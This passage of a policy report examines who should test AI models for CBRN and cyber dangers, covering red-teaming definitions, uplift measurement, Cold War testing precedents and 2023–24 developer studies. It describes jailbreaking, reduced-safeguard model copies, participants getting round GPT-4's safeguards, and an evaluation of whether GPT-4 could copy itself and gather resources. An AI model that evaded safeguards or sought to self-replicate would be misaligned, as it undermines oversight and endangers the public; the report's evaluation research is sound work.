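# Who should test AI models for national-security dangers: governments, independent specialists and developers

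## What testing a model for dangerous capabilities involves

Large AI models learn from broad collections of text, code and images, and their developers cannot fully predict which abilities a new model will have. Most are useful, but a few could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or break into computer systems. Developers, independent testing organisations and government bodies all test for these dangerous abilities, often before a model's release, but they disagree about who should lead. Good tests require knowledge that few people have, some of which is secret by law.

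Dangerous-capability red-teaming means probing an AI model to find out how much, if at all, it could help someone cause serious harm. This help is called uplift, and it is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they already have, such as search engines and textbooks.

### What the term covers

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. It reached AI through cybersecurity, where skilled hackers attack a network to expose its weaknesses, and became less precise along the way. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found after a workshop with testers from government, universities and companies that people often use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", and that the purpose of red-teaming depends on who does it. A company selling a product may worry about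 false or banned outputs, while a national-security body may worry about society-wide harm.

US agencies also disagree about what red-teaming means. The glossary of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, define it as third-party evaluation. By that definition, a developer that tests its own model is not red-teaming, though developers use the word for such testing.

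People confuse red-teaming for dangerous capabilities with several related activities, especially the testing of safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from drawing on a dangerous capability. Safeguard testing measures how hard these protections are to get past, while capability testing measures what a user could do with the model without them. A model can therefore look safe on one test and dangerous on the other. A weak model with no filters may be harmless, while a strong model with good filters becomes dangerous once somebody finds a way round them. NIST treats the two as separate practices and uses the term "red-team" for safeguard testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "red-team exercise" for both. Readers therefore learn little from the label on a published result about what the testers measured.

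"Red-teaming" also refers to testing whether a chatbot can be made to produce slurs, falsehoods or other unwanted text. Large numbers of people can help with this kind of testing. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where about 2,200 participants had 50 minutes each to attempt up to 21 tasks. Such a short session is a poor way to learn whether a model could guide someone through the synthesis of a nerve agent, and most participants could not recognise a correct answer.

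Finally, governments test the AI systems they use. CISA scans such systems for vulnerabilities, checks their configuration and tries to break into them, both for federal bodies and for others. The worry is that an attacker could subvert a system or that it could fail its users. Spring and Bawa list this work separately from CISA's part in testing advanced models before release. The distinction matters because a government office can be good at one and have no staff for the other.

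### The steps of a test

A test starts with a threat scenario. NIST asks for a description of the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how that use would lead to harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example in which a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 tries to synthesise one of the pathogens or toxins that US law controls most tightly. The rest of the test depends on the choice of actor, because advice that greatly improves a novice's chances may add nothing to those of a state weapons programme, which already employs expert scientists.

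Testers then turn the scenario into tasks with an answer key. They can seldom set the harmful task itself, since nobody will ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use substitutes such as producing a harmless virus that demands similar technique, carrying out one difficult step of a longer process, or answering written questions about why an experiment failed. Each substitution makes the results weaker evidence about the harmful task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to show that a substitute task predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about dangerous ones.

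Experts are also needed to write and check the answer key. In a sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues, two microbiologists with doctorates write the grading rubric, two others check it, and the team drops any questions the checkers disagree on. A good answer key to a question about weapons can also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. The standard therefore lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them.

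Next the testers need a reduced-safeguard version of the model, a copy with its safeguards weakened or removed. If they test only the public product, a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could reach by jailbreaking, which means tricking the model past its safeguards. When a model runs only on its developer's own computers, only the developer can supply this copy. CSET suggests that exercises aimed at the safeguards should always include the unguarded copy too, so that testers can compare it with the guarded one. Removing safeguards does not always raise scores. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI results in which the guarded model did better on some chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that made the other copy compliant had also damaged its abilities.

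The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation gives false reassurance, because a capable model that has not been pushed hard can get the same score as one that cannot do the task. Tools alone can change the result. NIST reports that in pilot studies by the US and British government institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run code and use biology software. Testers also have less time than users will collectively have after release, and NIST asks them to allow for that gap when they interpret a low score.

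A score means little without a human baseline, the performance of people who do the same task without the model. An expert baseline shows whether the model's answers reach a professional standard, while a novice baseline shows how much the model adds to what novices can do. To measure uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend collecting three sets of results: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone results help to separate real collaboration from cases in which a person merely passes on the model's output. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory trial close to this design, in which novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, and Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports on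 red-teaming rarely include any baseline of this kind.

Scoring is simple when the answer is a number or the test is whether a program breaks into a target machine. For a long set of laboratory instructions, specialists have to judge whether someone could follow them and succeed. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether these graders knew which answers came from a machine, how many graded each answer and how often they disagreed. Some testers use another AI model as the grader, which saves money but can introduce bias, such as higher scores for answers from the grader's own family of models.

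The last step is to judge the risk, and the test results are only part of the evidence. NIST lists the severity of the possible harm, the difference the model makes to a given actor, and the chance that it removes a real barrier. Some barriers are technical, such as the tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists seldom write down) needed for laboratory work. Others are operational, such as money, premises and suppliers who check their customers. Controls on materials may matter more than any information the model can provide. Testers can protect this judgement from wishful thinking by setting the criteria in advance. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is treated as strong evidence that the model lacks the worrying ability, while a higher score is only a reason to test further.

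### A worked example

In an invented example, 20% of novices succeed at a laboratory task without the model and 35% succeed with it. Uplift is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points as a difference and 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio.

Two results can match on one figure and differ widely on the other. A rise from 2% to 17% is also 15 points, but its ratio is 8.5. A rise from 2% to 3.5% again has a ratio of 1.75, but is only 1.5 points. The baseline also limits how high the ratio can go. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a study might plan to detect, but with a baseline of 20% the ratio reaches 5 only if everyone with the model succeeds. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that result as a flag for the highest scrutiny. In a small trial this result can occur by chance, since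 a group of 20 can easily produce no successes even if the true rate is several per cent.

Sample size limits the main example as well. With 20 people in each group, the result is four successes against seven, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +42 points, so the trial could not establish that the model helps. With 200 in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 6 to 24 points.

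Even a large trial would not settle the harder question of whether the task is what stops people from doing harm. Suppose the task is one part of making a weapon, the model helps with no other part, and the chances of success at each part multiply. The same trial result could then correspond to very different increases in the overall chance of making the weapon, depending on how likely people are to complete the other parts.

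| What a specialist finds (invented numbers) | Whole project without model | Whole project with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is the main obstacle; novices manage the rest 90% of the time | 18% | 31.5% | 13.5 points | 1.75 |
| Another step is the main obstacle; novices manage the rest 1% of the time | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.15 points | 1.75 |
| Novices can skip the task by buying the product, and then succeed 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 1 |

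The figures 15 and 1.75 are not enough to distinguish these rows. That takes someone who knows how such weapons are made, where past attempts failed and what a supplier will sell to a stranger. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, raises this problem about real tests. They arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks, though Epoch AI is unsure how strong this objection is. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats its agreed threshold for biological risk mainly as a prompt for further assessment or more safeguards. A specialist can also be wrong, and a model may help with several steps at once, in which case a trial of one step would underestimate its help.

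### Who can test, and what it means to lead

Developers, independent evaluators and government agencies could each do this testing. The developer knows how it built the model and controls the first release. An independent evaluator is a testing organisation that is neither the developer nor a government body, whoever pays it. Government agencies know things about hostile groups, past incidents and weapons that companies usually do not. People publicly debated the case for each in 2024 and 2025, but all three need the same four things to do the work.

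Testers need access to the model, and the public service is often not enough. Ee and colleagues want outside testers to be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) and compare related versions, under security that keeps the model itself from leaking. Testing also requires people who know the domain well enough to write the tasks and recognise a dangerous answer. For some CBRN questions, those people work mainly in government, and Ee and colleagues expect developers to seek partnerships there or pay more for the experts they can hire.

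Testers also need legal authority to hold both the information they bring and whatever the model produces. Classification is the strictest limit, and it applies from the start when testing models for nuclear dangers. NIST warns that even in unclassified work, export controls and the rules on hazardous biological research can restrict what testers communicate and to whom.

The fourth need is freedom to report bad news. A tester whom the developer chooses, pays and can drop has a reason to soften its findings, and a government office may have political or commercial reasons for silence. Ee and colleagues judge independence by who selects the testers, who sets their scope and methods, and who decides which results go to whom. They also list time, money and computing power among outside testers' needs. Without these, the other four needs cannot be met in practice.

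"Leading" a test can mean setting it, running it, judging the result or deciding on release. Setting it means choosing the scenario, the tasks and the score that would cause alarm. Running it means eliciting the model's capabilities and conducting the trials. Judging the result means saying how much risk the scores imply, and deciding on release requires the power to delay or restrict a model.

One organisation can do all of this, or several can share the work. For chemical and biological risks, NIST suggests that government agencies supply the threat profiles and the developer measures what its model can do, with both contributing to the assessment. The developer makes the final decision on release. NIST advises it to modify or delay a release if it cannot manage the risk, and to leave a margin for what attackers may learn later, but the guidance is voluntary. Under such an arrangement,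 a developer could still release a model after an outside specialist had designed and run the test and reported a serious danger.

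## Before AI: how governments tested what outsiders could do

Decades before the same question came up about AI models, US officials used three exercises to find out what a capable outsider could do with publicly available means. The exercises covered nuclear weapons, biological production and computer networks. In each, people with government backing played the outsider, and specialists with access to secrets judged how far the outsiders had got.

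### The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

In the early 1960s, US analysts expected more countries to seek nuclear weapons and called the unknown next one the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far such a country could get without stolen secrets. Under the rules reproduced in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), a few well-trained people were to design a credible nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified sources.

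In May 1964 the laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on weapons. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment ran for almost three and took about three person-years of work.

The physicists could use any unclassified source they found, as long as they recorded it. They could also request computing, literature searches and experiments, but each request had to be specific and submitted in writing to a committee of laboratory staff. They were to assume they could get any material in any shape, so manufacturing and procurement were not part of the problem. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that communication was in writing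 because even a raised eyebrow could have given information away. The committee never volunteered information, and Frank suggested that it would answer a question accurately without telling the physicists they were on the wrong track.

The three participants worked inside a weapons laboratory, where it was awkward to keep them ignorant of weapons work. They kept a log of possible leaks, including the buildings they had entered and the remarks they had overheard. Dobson once walked away from a colleague who had begun to talk about how weapons work. The three also wondered what a paperweight on another colleague's desk was, but they did not want to ask and never found out. Most of the leaks in the declassified log look trivial, but government reviewers cut some passages, so an outside reader cannot tell how much the hints helped.

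Cleared specialists "tested" the designers' ideas without building a bomb. The designers described an experiment or a calculation, and laboratory staff sent back results, using only techniques from the open literature. Two weapons physicists, Eby and Germain, then checked the final design with computer codes that the designers did not have. They disputed some of the designers' figures and wrote that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. In April 1967 the laboratory told the designers to assume that the device had been fired and gave them the results, and the committee gave them a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

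The fullest modern account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable.

The success was limited because the rules had excluded the production of nuclear material, which the National Security Archive still considers the most significant barrier. The laboratory estimated that a plutonium production facility would cost about $60 million, plus roughly $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

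Other conditions held them back. They had no colleagues to criticise their ideas face to face, and at first they put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it interested them more, and believed they could have submitted the easier one much sooner. Eby and Germain objected that a government in a hurry might not make the same choice. The three years are therefore a poor guide to how long a country would need, which could be more or less.

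Only people with secret knowledge of real weapons, such as those at Livermore, could say whether the design would work. The rules barred the designers from seeing secrets, but they still needed security clearances because whatever they worked out became Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear-weapon information that is secret from the moment it exists. After the test, Dobson and Selden presented the project to the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and other cleared audiences in the style of a television news programme. According to the Nuclear Museum, civilian officials were stunned but the scientists were not surprised.

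At the time of those briefings, the only unclassified facts were that the team had used open sources and that it had succeeded. The government has since released the rules, the names and some of the history, but it still withholds the main conclusions, the list of publications the team used and most of the design. When a member of the public requested the full design report through MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) replied that it had found the document but declassification would take "quite a long time".

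The National Planning Association, a private body, had already examined part of this question in a study of the Nth country problem published in 1960. The Livermore designers, who later passed through three levels of understanding themselves, judged that the study's technical authors had reached the first. Those authors could not have found out how far they were from a working design. A private group could have hired three good physicists and given them a library, but it could not lawfully have kept their notebooks without government clearance, and it had no weapons designers to assess the result.

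### Project BACCHUS, around 1999 to 2000

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, later tried something similar with biology. It assembled a small production facility from commercial equipment in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) describes a tour of the facility with an Army spokeswoman. The laboratory filled a room of about 20 by 10 feet, cost $1.6 million and ran twice, in November 1999 and August 2000. It produced only simulants, which are harmless organisms with properties similar to those of weapon agents.

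*Nevada Test Site*, a page by the research group GlobalSecurity.org, dates the programme's start to 1997 and puts the cost at roughly $1 million, while AlterNet dates the start to 1998. The spelling of the name also varies, but it stands for "Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures". A signature is any trace that could reveal from outside what is happening in a building. The agency wanted to know whether somebody could put such a plant together using ordinary suppliers, and whether American sensors on the ground, in aircraft or in space would notice it.

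The public learned the answer to the first question, but whether the sensors worked remains secret. The first answer is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do than the reports of a cheap germ factory suggested, because Pentagon experts did the work. Ritchie said that the job required some technical knowledge and that a person without it, such as herself, would struggle, but no such person tried. The agency also used simulants, so its staff did not have to obtain a dangerous strain or survive working with it, as a real attacker would.

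The agency and the people who ran the sensors had the information needed to judge the tests. Ritchie could not tell the reporter how many people had worked in the laboratory or whether the tests had yielded any results. Some senior officials knew no more. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the *New York Times* report that revealed the project, quoted former officials who said that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the factory. But the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, claimed that all such work had gone through legal, interagency and congressional review, according to a transcript in *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (International Information Programs, 2001). She gave details only about a separate anthrax project.

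A private laboratory could probably have done the construction, since the equipment was on open sale and the organisms were harmless. But it could not have borrowed classified sensors to point at the building, or learned how well they performed. So the case for government leadership was much stronger for detection than for construction.

The dispute that followed concerned the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its first article bans making or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, along with weapons and equipment designed for their hostile use. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that the article does not mention research or distinguish offensive from defensive research. Whether research complies therefore depends largely on why a government does it,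 which outsiders find hard to verify when the research is secret.

Government officials disagreed most sharply over a different project, in which the CIA built and tested a partial model of a Soviet germ bomb. Miller and colleagues report that a State Department official thought the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, while CIA and White House lawyers thought the defensive purpose made it legal. The Nevada factory became part of the same public argument because the newspaper disclosed the projects together. The factory is easier to defend because it used simulants and involved no weapon.

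Lawyers and diplomats also disagreed. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". A European official worried that other states would find it easier to pass off suspect work as biodefence. James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, told Miller and colleagues that the research was "foolish, but not illegal", and that the government should have done it openly.

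Clarke defended the secrecy by saying that hostile states should learn as little as possible. But when reporters pressed her, she said she did not think the published details had harmed the programme. Her answer supports disclosing that an exercise took place and why, while withholding the methods and the sensor results.

Plans for a new federal biodefence laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), raised the treaty question again. A 2004 presentation proposed that its staff grow, modify and disperse pathogens to assess threats. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) notes that the planners originally intended to classify all of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *NBACC director says they will not create threats at lab* warned that parts of the plan could be interpreted as a breach of the convention.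 A government that studies a danger by reproducing it needs to show other countries that it is not building a weapon, and secrecy rules out most ways of doing so.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The third exercise tested the Defense Department itself. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced exercise in which a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, played hackers hired by a hostile state. By the usual account, the team could use only publicly available tools and techniques, not the NSA's secret ones. It still broke into military networks, including some at the US Pacific Command. The scenario also included attacks on civilian power and emergency telephone systems, which the team only simulated.

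Judging the results of this exercise required less secret knowledge than judging those of the nuclear one. An intruder can prove that they got into a computer without needing a weapons designer to confirm it. It was harder to judge how much damage the access would have allowed. The organisers needed to know what each network did and how commanders relied on it, and much of that was classified. Military leaders and cleared officials saw the detailed findings, while the public had to rely on what the Pentagon chose to release.

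Private security firms were already breaking into clients' networks by agreement, so people outside government had the skills too. But without the department's authority, the same intrusion would have been a crime. A contractor could have received that authority, but only the department could grant it, keep most of the defenders unaware of the test and decide which command systems could be attacked.

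The exercise showed that the department's computers were vulnerable and that no single office was responsible for defending its networks as a whole. In February 1998 real intruders, among them two Californian teenagers, got into unclassified military systems, which made it hard to dismiss the warning as a product of the exercise's design. That December the department set up a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, whose work eventually passed to US Cyber Command. The exercise and the real break-ins came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the change.

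### Small numbers, no comparison and little outside checking

All three exercises showed that something was possible, but not how likely it was. Livermore tested only one team on one problem, so its success is consistent with very different estimates of the danger. A failure would have been even harder to interpret, because the task might have been too difficult, the three physicists might have been unsuited to it, or the written-only rule might have been too restrictive.

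None of the exercises had a control group either. Livermore did not give a second team fewer computers or a poorer library, so nobody could tell which resource had made the difference. In Nevada, a group of novices with the same budget would have helped to show how much the equipment contributed and how much the experts did. Later trials with AI models added that kind of comparison. The NSA exercise came closest to measuring the tools themselves, because its participants could not use secret tools and succeeded with public ones, but they were still professionals from an intelligence service. The following year, teenagers unintentionally provided the missing example of what people without that professional background could do.

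Outsiders could check very little of this. Secrecy was justified where publication would have revealed a weapon design, and even the National Security Archive finds it difficult to fault special protection for such information. But the archive objects that reviewers cut too much from the 1969 Livermore report, apparently including some facts the government had already released in the 1967 report, and it has appealed.

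## 2023 and early 2024: developers hire outside specialists

At Livermore, only experienced weapons physicists could judge whether the newcomers' design would work. The companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, had a similar problem in 2022. Their engineers could get a model to write about growing a pathogen or enriching uranium, but most could not tell whether the answer was correct, went beyond a textbook, or would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

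The models' fluent writing made it harder for non-specialists to judge which answers were dangerous. Confident laboratory instructions might alarm a programmer even though a virologist would see that the instructions wouldn't work. The programmer might also overlook a dull remark about equipment that solves the problem an attacker is stuck on. Developers therefore hired specialists who could tell which answers would help an attacker.

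### OpenAI's experts and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when the model was released in March 2023, includes a system card, a developer's public account of a model's risks and how it tested for them. More than 50 experts took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, but also law, education and healthcare, so only some of them worked on weapons. They tested several early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards.

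The weapons specialists covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was quick access to public but hard-to-find information, which would mostly help people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and the wrong ones often sounded persuasive. The specialists could not get the model to design a new biochemical substance, and OpenAI noted that an attacker would still need equipment and controlled materials.

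One tester learned a little about how well the controls on materials work. The tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, yet the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or somebody had made a mistake with the parcel. One parcel is weak evidence about suppliers in general, but the tester could not have obtained it by questioning the chatbot alone.

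OpenAI also contracted cybersecurity specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at turning them into working attacks.

In its account of the weapons tests, OpenAI did not say how many specialists took part, how many questions they asked or how long they spent. It published sample answers only where it judged them too vague to help anyone make a dangerous substance. It did say that most of the specialists had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it thought the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

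### Anthropic's biosecurity project

The second exercise focused on biology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* in July 2023. It describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. If that is the sum of each person's hours, it comes to about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

Anthropic and the experts began by defining what information would be dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer seldom matters much, because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information. The experts then learned to question and jailbreak the model through a secure connection without the monitoring on Anthropic's public service. Anthropic used their work to build numerical tests it could repeat on later models.

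The experts found that models at the time sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but more common in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought that LLMs without protections could help someone misuse biology faster than the internet alone, and do things they otherwise could not. It thought both effects were probably small but growing quickly, and warned that they could become a real danger within two to three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of information an attacker would need.

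The comparison with the internet seems to have been based on judgement, since Anthropic still listed measuring how much LLMs speed people up, compared with a search engine, as a future experiment. It did not name the experts or publish any questions or scores, because it considered the details "highly sensitive". It briefed government officials and other AI companies on them, but the public could not check the two-to-three-year warning.

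### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, five days before Anthropic published its account, leading AI developers announced voluntary commitments at the White House, including "internal and external security testing". The commitments, as Anthropic quoted them, aimed to address "some of the most significant sources of AI risks", such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says that the company had supported including red-teaming and that more developers made the commitments later.

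The quoted wording listed national-security subjects but did not define "external". A developer could choose its own contractor, limit what the contractor tested and keep the results private, and still claim to have done external testing. An executive order that October required developers of the most advanced models to report test results to the federal government, but not to publish them.

### RAND's planning exercise

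Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet compared separate groups of people working with and without a model. Two studies published in January 2024 made this comparison. Both tested 2023 models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so their results don't show how dangerous current systems are.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Of the 45 researchers, 27 came from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm of biosecurity specialists.

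The main comparison used twelve teams and four scenarios. The attackers in the scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It never identified the models, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

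Four judges scored each plan's biology and four scored its operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans independently, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. The final viability score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with 3 for both gets 3, while one with 5 and 1 gets only about 2.2, although the ordinary average of each is 3.

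Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan scored 7 or higher, the satisfactory range.

The study was too small to detect modest effects. Mouton and colleagues calculated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a 0.22-point difference would take a sample ten times larger. Their published figures imply a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are consistent with a model making the plans clearly worse or improving them by most of a point.

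Who was on a team mattered far more than whether it had a model. RAND added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. A third extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is probably too high, because only four judges saw the plan and they didn't hold the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND found that this team succeeded by carefully reading academic papers, which it could have done without the model.

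Safeguards may also have hidden some of what LLM A could do. It refused so many detailed questions that its teams often went back to Google, and RAND did not test a version with reduced safeguards. The participants' own impressions were not reliable either. One team said it had got what it needed from LLM B, but the plan it then wrote scored lowest of the main twelve.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized RAND for announcing that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack when it had studied only planning. RAND was more careful in the full report, acknowledging that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

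### OpenAI's biological-threat study

OpenAI tested individuals on short tasks rather than teams on whole plans. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The students used the standard model, but the biologists used a version that OpenAI had prepared to answer dangerous questions.

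Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. Participants had up to five hours under supervision and typically took about three.

A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10. A second expert confirmed the grades, and an AI grader also checked them. Neither human grader knew who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, time or difficulty, but average accuracy and completeness were higher with GPT-4 in both groups.

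| Study | Group with a model | Measure | Average change compared with internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Both models together | Viability, 1–9 | −0.22 | p = 0.64 |
| Mouton and colleagues | LLM A | Viability, 1–9 | +0.12 | p = 0.87 |
| Mouton and colleagues | LLM B | Viability, 1–9 | −0.56 | p = 0.25 |
| OpenAI | Biologists | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.88 | Not significant after correction |
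| OpenAI | Biologists | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.82 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI | Students | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.25 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI | Students | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.41 | Not significant after correction |

The last column reflects a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI applied this correction because it had compared the groups on many measures and tasks, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance. No difference was significant after the correction, but according to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

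So the finding of "at most a mild uplift" depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI tested. OpenAI criticised the standard method, which guards against false alarms, because missing a real danger could be much worse. It also had no agreed way to decide how large an increase would be dangerous. It chose an accuracy score of 8 as a rough threshold, and on almost every task more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

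With 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. Adding participants would have cost more money and taught more people about making biological weapons. OpenAI kept the number down partly because of this second concern, and noted that each repetition of the test would expose a new group to the information.

The larger gain among biologists is also hard to interpret, because the study cannot separate the effect of their greater knowledge of biology from the effect of using the version that did not refuse requests. Some students spent much of their time trying to get round GPT-4's safeguards. The gains in completeness may partly reflect writing habits, since LLMs tend to produce long answers while people often leave out details they have found.

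OpenAI suggested that the unguarded version, the larger sample and the different tasks might explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. The two results are compatible, because each study could have missed a small effect. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), gave novices some uplift in a small trial, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

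### How much the developers controlled

RAND paid for its study from donations and its own income. RAND and Gryphon designed the exercise and supplied the teams, but RAND still relied on AI companies for access to the models. In the other exercises, the developer of the model being tested made most of the decisions.

The developer chose the experts. CSET points out that a company decides whom to recruit, and what they test for, based on its own predictions about what might go wrong. A danger that nobody at the company has thought of may therefore go untested, however good the specialists are.

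The pool of specialists was also small. Gryphon wrote OpenAI's tasks, designed the scoring guide, supplied the main grader and ran the ethics review. It had also provided 18 of RAND's 45 attackers and two of its eight judges, and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows that OpenAI worked with Gryphon again on its next major model. The two January studies are therefore less independent of each other than they look, because if Gryphon misjudged which steps of an attack are hard, the mistake could have affected both. A firm with so few possible customers also has a reason to keep them happy, and this problem became central to the debate over independent testing in 2024 and 2025.

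OpenAI paid the participants in its January study and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, pass a criminal background check and be US citizens or permanent residents. The biologists also had to hand over their phones. These precautions were sensible for a study of biological weapons, but the non-disclosure agreements meant that a participant who thought OpenAI had played down the danger could not use the details to prove it. OpenAI released data from the study but withheld the tasks and the scoring guide, so outsiders could recheck its calculations but could not judge whether it had set the right tasks.

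A developer's limits on access to its model could weaken a test even when a separate organisation ran it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. But according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the group could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version released to the public, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

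None of this proves that the developers distorted the specialists' findings. Anthropic publicly warned that models like its own could soon become dangerous, which was unlikely to help sell them. But it announced remedies at the same time, and neither company reported a finding that would have stopped a release, so these exercises cannot show whether a developer would have published one.

### The case for keeping the lead in-house

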